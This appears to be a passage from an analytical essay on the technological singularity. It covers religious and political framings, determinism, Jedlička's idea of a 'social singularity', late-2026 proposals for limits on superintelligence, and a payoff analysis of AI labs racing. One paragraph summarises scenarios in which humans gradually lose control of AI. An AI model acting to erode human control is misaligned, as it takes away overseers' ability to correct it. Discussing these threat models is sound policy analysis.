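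Judging by their names, these ideas seem to match the futures in that order. Prometheus stole fire from the gods, "spontaneous order" was the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for what markets produce, and a scalar is a quantity on a single scale. If so, supporters of the three ideas would disagree about, for example, a risky brain implant. A Promethean would let anyone who wants one have it. A believer in spontaneous order would let companies compete to see which implants survive. Someone who adds up interests would consider how implants affect the chances of everyone who might ever live, and might forbid them.

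Taillandier traces these futures to attempts to rebuild liberalism after the Second World War. A related essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, sorts transhumanist visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones, and lists preserving intelligence and civilisation by reducing the risk of extinction among their themes. The idea of the singularity therefore has political as well as religious origins. The political ones are probably more useful for predicting what its believers will do, because a belief that we will overcome death gives little indication of whether someone would support regulating an implant.

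### What a resemblance can show

None of this shows that the singularity won't happen. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Radiation left over from the early universe later convinced most physicists that Lemaître had been broadly right.

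Mareš's four steps are also easy to satisfy. The campaign against smallpox fits them. The disease had killed people for thousands of years, campaigners looked forward to a world without it, they put their hopes in a vaccine, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared it eradicated. Revolutionary communism fits them just as well, but its classless society never arrived. Because the pattern fits both a success and a failure, we can't use it to predict which the singularity will resemble.

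Mareš mostly avoids this mistake. He writes that what matters is how the myth shapes expectations, not whether the singularity occurs. But his conclusion calls its promises "unfulfillable", and the comparison with religion doesn't support that claim. He also mentions technical doubts, such as Vaclav Smil's argument that every exponential curve eventually levels off, but those doubts have to support the conclusion by themselves.

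The comparison with religion is more useful as a warning about motives. Someone who badly wants to escape death has a reason to believe the singularity will come soon enough to save them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked whether people who predict human-level AI tend to place it just inside their own lifetimes, and found no real sign of it. They did find that a large share of predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the predictor was writing, which is a flaw in the forecasts but little evidence of a religious motive.

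Prophets and forecasters both move their dates when one passes, but a forecaster should be able to point to new evidence for the change. The AI Futures Project met this standard when it brought its dates forward after METR measured faster research at Anthropic, even if it moved them too far.

The charge that belief in the singularity is religious seems fairer when believers appeal to purpose instead of evidence. Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny", and he treats the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. If that is its purpose, a decade of slow progress in computer chips can't count against his view. The criticism about determinism also applies here, because people have little to decide if the universe is heading toward a set end.

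### How the future came to look fixed

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this way of thinking back well before von Neumann. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal output and derived from it a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. (By coincidence or not, that is within a few years of the dates Korotayev got from lists of milestones.)

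In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than about how it would happen, and he called the details "not important". Ten years later he gave reasons for expecting it, including the pressure of competition. Kurzweil then presented acceleration as a law of the whole cosmos. Altman has described technological progress as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, avoids cosmic purposes in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but Fisher and Severini think he merely replaces them with "technology", which he treats as a single thing with its own fate.

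Other writers claim only that superintelligence is likely. Bostrom, for example, rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the survey results still reflect those arguments, because people who already believe in human-level AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. Only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. The complaint is fair, but this bias probably doesn't fully explain the results. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences in 2023, the combined forecast was still a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

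Sceptics such as Modis can be determinists too, if they think growth must follow an S-curve. Fisher and Severini object that his model is circular, since an S-curve can describe only growth that has a ceiling.

Their own sketch of the future also leaves out a society that could build something but decides not to. They describe three possible worlds, in which progress stagnates because bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady because the two keep pace, or runs away because innovations grow faster.

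*The Technological Singularity as a Transition Beyond the Human: The Sociotechnological Account* leaves room for human decisions in what seems to be its best argument. Companies and states that believe human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first, so if it does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This differs from the inevitability of an eclipse, which happens whatever anyone believes, because the race continues only while the competitors expect one another to keep racing.

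### Jedlička's mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, builds a theory around this kind of feedback. He distinguishes two forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In the weaker form, society pushes back, but technical momentum still drives most of the change. He grants that determinists usefully point out hard limits, such as how much energy a machine needs, that apply whatever people want.

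Jedlička criticizes recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control of AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues imagine humans losing influence over the economy, culture and government as machines do more of the work. Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines many smaller harms gradually accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička objects that all the feedback in these scenarios makes things worse and that the people in them barely resist. He names several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

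The first is interpretation, and his example is a bank run. Suppose 1,000 customers have each put $100 in a bank, and the bank has lent out $80,000 and kept $20,000 in cash. It can pay only 200 customers today, so you can safely leave your money there only if you expect fewer than 200 to withdraw theirs. Even if the loans are sound, the bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and rush to withdraw. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it works much like the falling share price that Veitas and Weinbaum describe. Jedlička applies the idea to jobs, arguing that the politics of layoffs will depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public thinks it did.

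Beliefs affect events more once people organise around them. Marx's analysis of capitalism gave both workers' movements and their enemies a cause. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and a resistance of people who have lost work or independence. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI.

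Early choices can also be hard to undo. In 1846, an act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" between railways with different track widths. American railways used more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička expects early decisions about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model's weights to be similarly hard to reverse. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. He thinks Europe's job protection and social security might soften the shock, while the Chinese state can control both the technology and what people say about it.

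His last mechanism concerns affection. In one study he cites, children at home with robots designed for touch and warmth became attached to them within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away, even though the robots couldn't talk. Other people may resist such machines because they feel their freedom is being limited, a response psychologists call reactance. The same product could therefore create some of AI's most loyal defenders and angriest opponents.

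The historical examples give his argument only limited support. As he admits, the machine-breakers lost, and factories kept their looms. Germany's nuclear power stations would have been a better example. Public opposition and an accident in Japan led politicians to set a date for closing them, and the last three shut in 2023. People did refuse a working technology in this case, but their refusal applied only within Germany.

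### When the expectation comes first

Jedlička thinks society can change before the technology arrives, whereas most writers assume it changes afterwards. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. People start to act as if the threshold were already near or certain, and their actions alter what happens to the technology. Protests and slow regulators count only if they become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

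Expecting a technology can hasten its development. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. That fear helped start the American project, though Germany never came close to building one. In a milder case from AI, two of DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's fund became one of the company's first backers. People who took the singularity seriously, some of them because it frightened them, helped pay for research that might bring it about.

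Expecting a technology can also hold it back. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Governments negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons partly because so many of them shared this fear, and today there are nine nuclear powers. Kennedy's prediction may have failed because people believed it. Jedlička thinks the idea of a technological singularity could prevent one in the same way. Or people could ignore the warnings, and the singularity could arrive anyway.

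Forecasting is harder when a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose superhuman AI would arrive in 2030 without interference, but governments would ban it if a trusted forecaster predicted any date before 2035. A forecast of 2030 would trigger the ban, so the AI wouldn't arrive. A forecast of 2040 wouldn't trigger the ban, and the AI would arrive ten years early. Any date the forecaster published would therefore be wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by attaching a condition, as the AI Futures Project does when it excludes a deliberate slowdown.

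The theory fits any outcome, because it allows expectation to speed up a technology, slow it down, prevent it or make no difference. Jedlička more or less concedes this. He says he is widening the range of scenarios, and he leaves others to find out when each mechanism decides the outcome. His definition is still useful because it sets out what a social singularity would have to change, so we can check whether a particular episode made those changes.

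### Limits, compacts and frameworks in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, for example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted such limits, with a shared measure called perplexity. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

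Politicians were saying similar things. Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

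Jedlička is at least partly right about the cause. OpenAI says explicitly in its statement that it is looking ahead to superintelligence, so it is responding to something it expects. Present systems surely contributed too, since they already prove theorems and speed up research, and it is hard to say how much of the alarm is about the future rather than the present.

It is much less clear that anything has changed except the talk. The statement that proposes limits also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and so far the proposal has no agreed number and gives nobody the power to say no. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because a rule that a company must prove its safeguards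 before continuing could delay a model by months if somebody outside the company judged the proof.

Perplexity is also a doubtful choice of measure. It describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in twenty on average (a geometric average), its perplexity is 20. At one in ten, its perplexity is 10. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this kind of prediction than even quite small language models. By this measure, machines passed us years ago, when they could barely do arithmetic. Perplexity might be useful for comparing models, but someone would still have to work out how it relates to the abilities people fear.

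The British and UN proposals are only days old, so it is too early to expect results, but there are some hints of what to expect. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 2023, Guterres took less than two weeks to respond to AI experts' warning about extinction with a set of proposals for governing AI. More than three years later he was still asking for a framework, and by METR's estimate, development at one leading company had roughly doubled in speed in the meantime.

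By Jedlička's own standard, then, there has been no social singularity yet. Expecting a singularity has changed what powerful people say, but nobody has shown that it has changed what they build. Clear evidence would be a company that could train a stronger model but doesn't because of an agreed limit, or a government that stops a company from training one. Such talk may even speed up development, since a company that asks for limits on superintelligence is also telling investors that it expects to be able to build it.

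### The reply from competition

A determinist would say this was predictable because companies and states compete, and whoever stops merely lets somebody else get there first, as Vinge argued. OpenAI describes the same pressures in its statement, praising competition between companies for driving progress and noting that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

This is a serious argument, but it runs together two situations. Imagine two labs that each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below are invented, and show what each outcome is worth to the first lab:

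| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| First lab races, and winning alone is risky | 3 | 1 |
| First lab races, and winning alone is a prize | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the first lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average. If winning alone is risky, racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so the lab should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. As in the bank run, each lab does what it expects the other to do, and Jedlička's mechanisms could tip both either way. If winning alone is a prize, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. The determinist is right in that case, because changing what the labs believe about each other would not change what they do.

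Altman and Brockman talk as if they were in the first situation. They say every frontier lab should be willing to make their commitment, which makes sense if each lab would hold back as long as the others did. If they are really in the second, they give up nothing by making the offer, because the others will never accept it. The two situations differ in whether a lab fears its own machine, so anyone who convinces the labs that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for its owner too changes the payoffs.

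Even in the first situation, a lab with many rivals may race although it trusts each of them. If it has nine rivals, needs all of them to hold back, and is independently 90% sure of each, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That is below one half, so the lab races. With only one rival, the chance would be 90% and the lab would hold back.

History doesn't support the strongest version of the determinist's argument, since states competing for survival have still limited some weapons. But their success has depended largely on whether they could check on one another. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, and nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme. AI falls between these cases. The largest data centres are hard to hide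 because they use so much electricity, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. But a better training method fits on a memory stick, and it can give the same ability with fewer chips than inspectors would be looking for.
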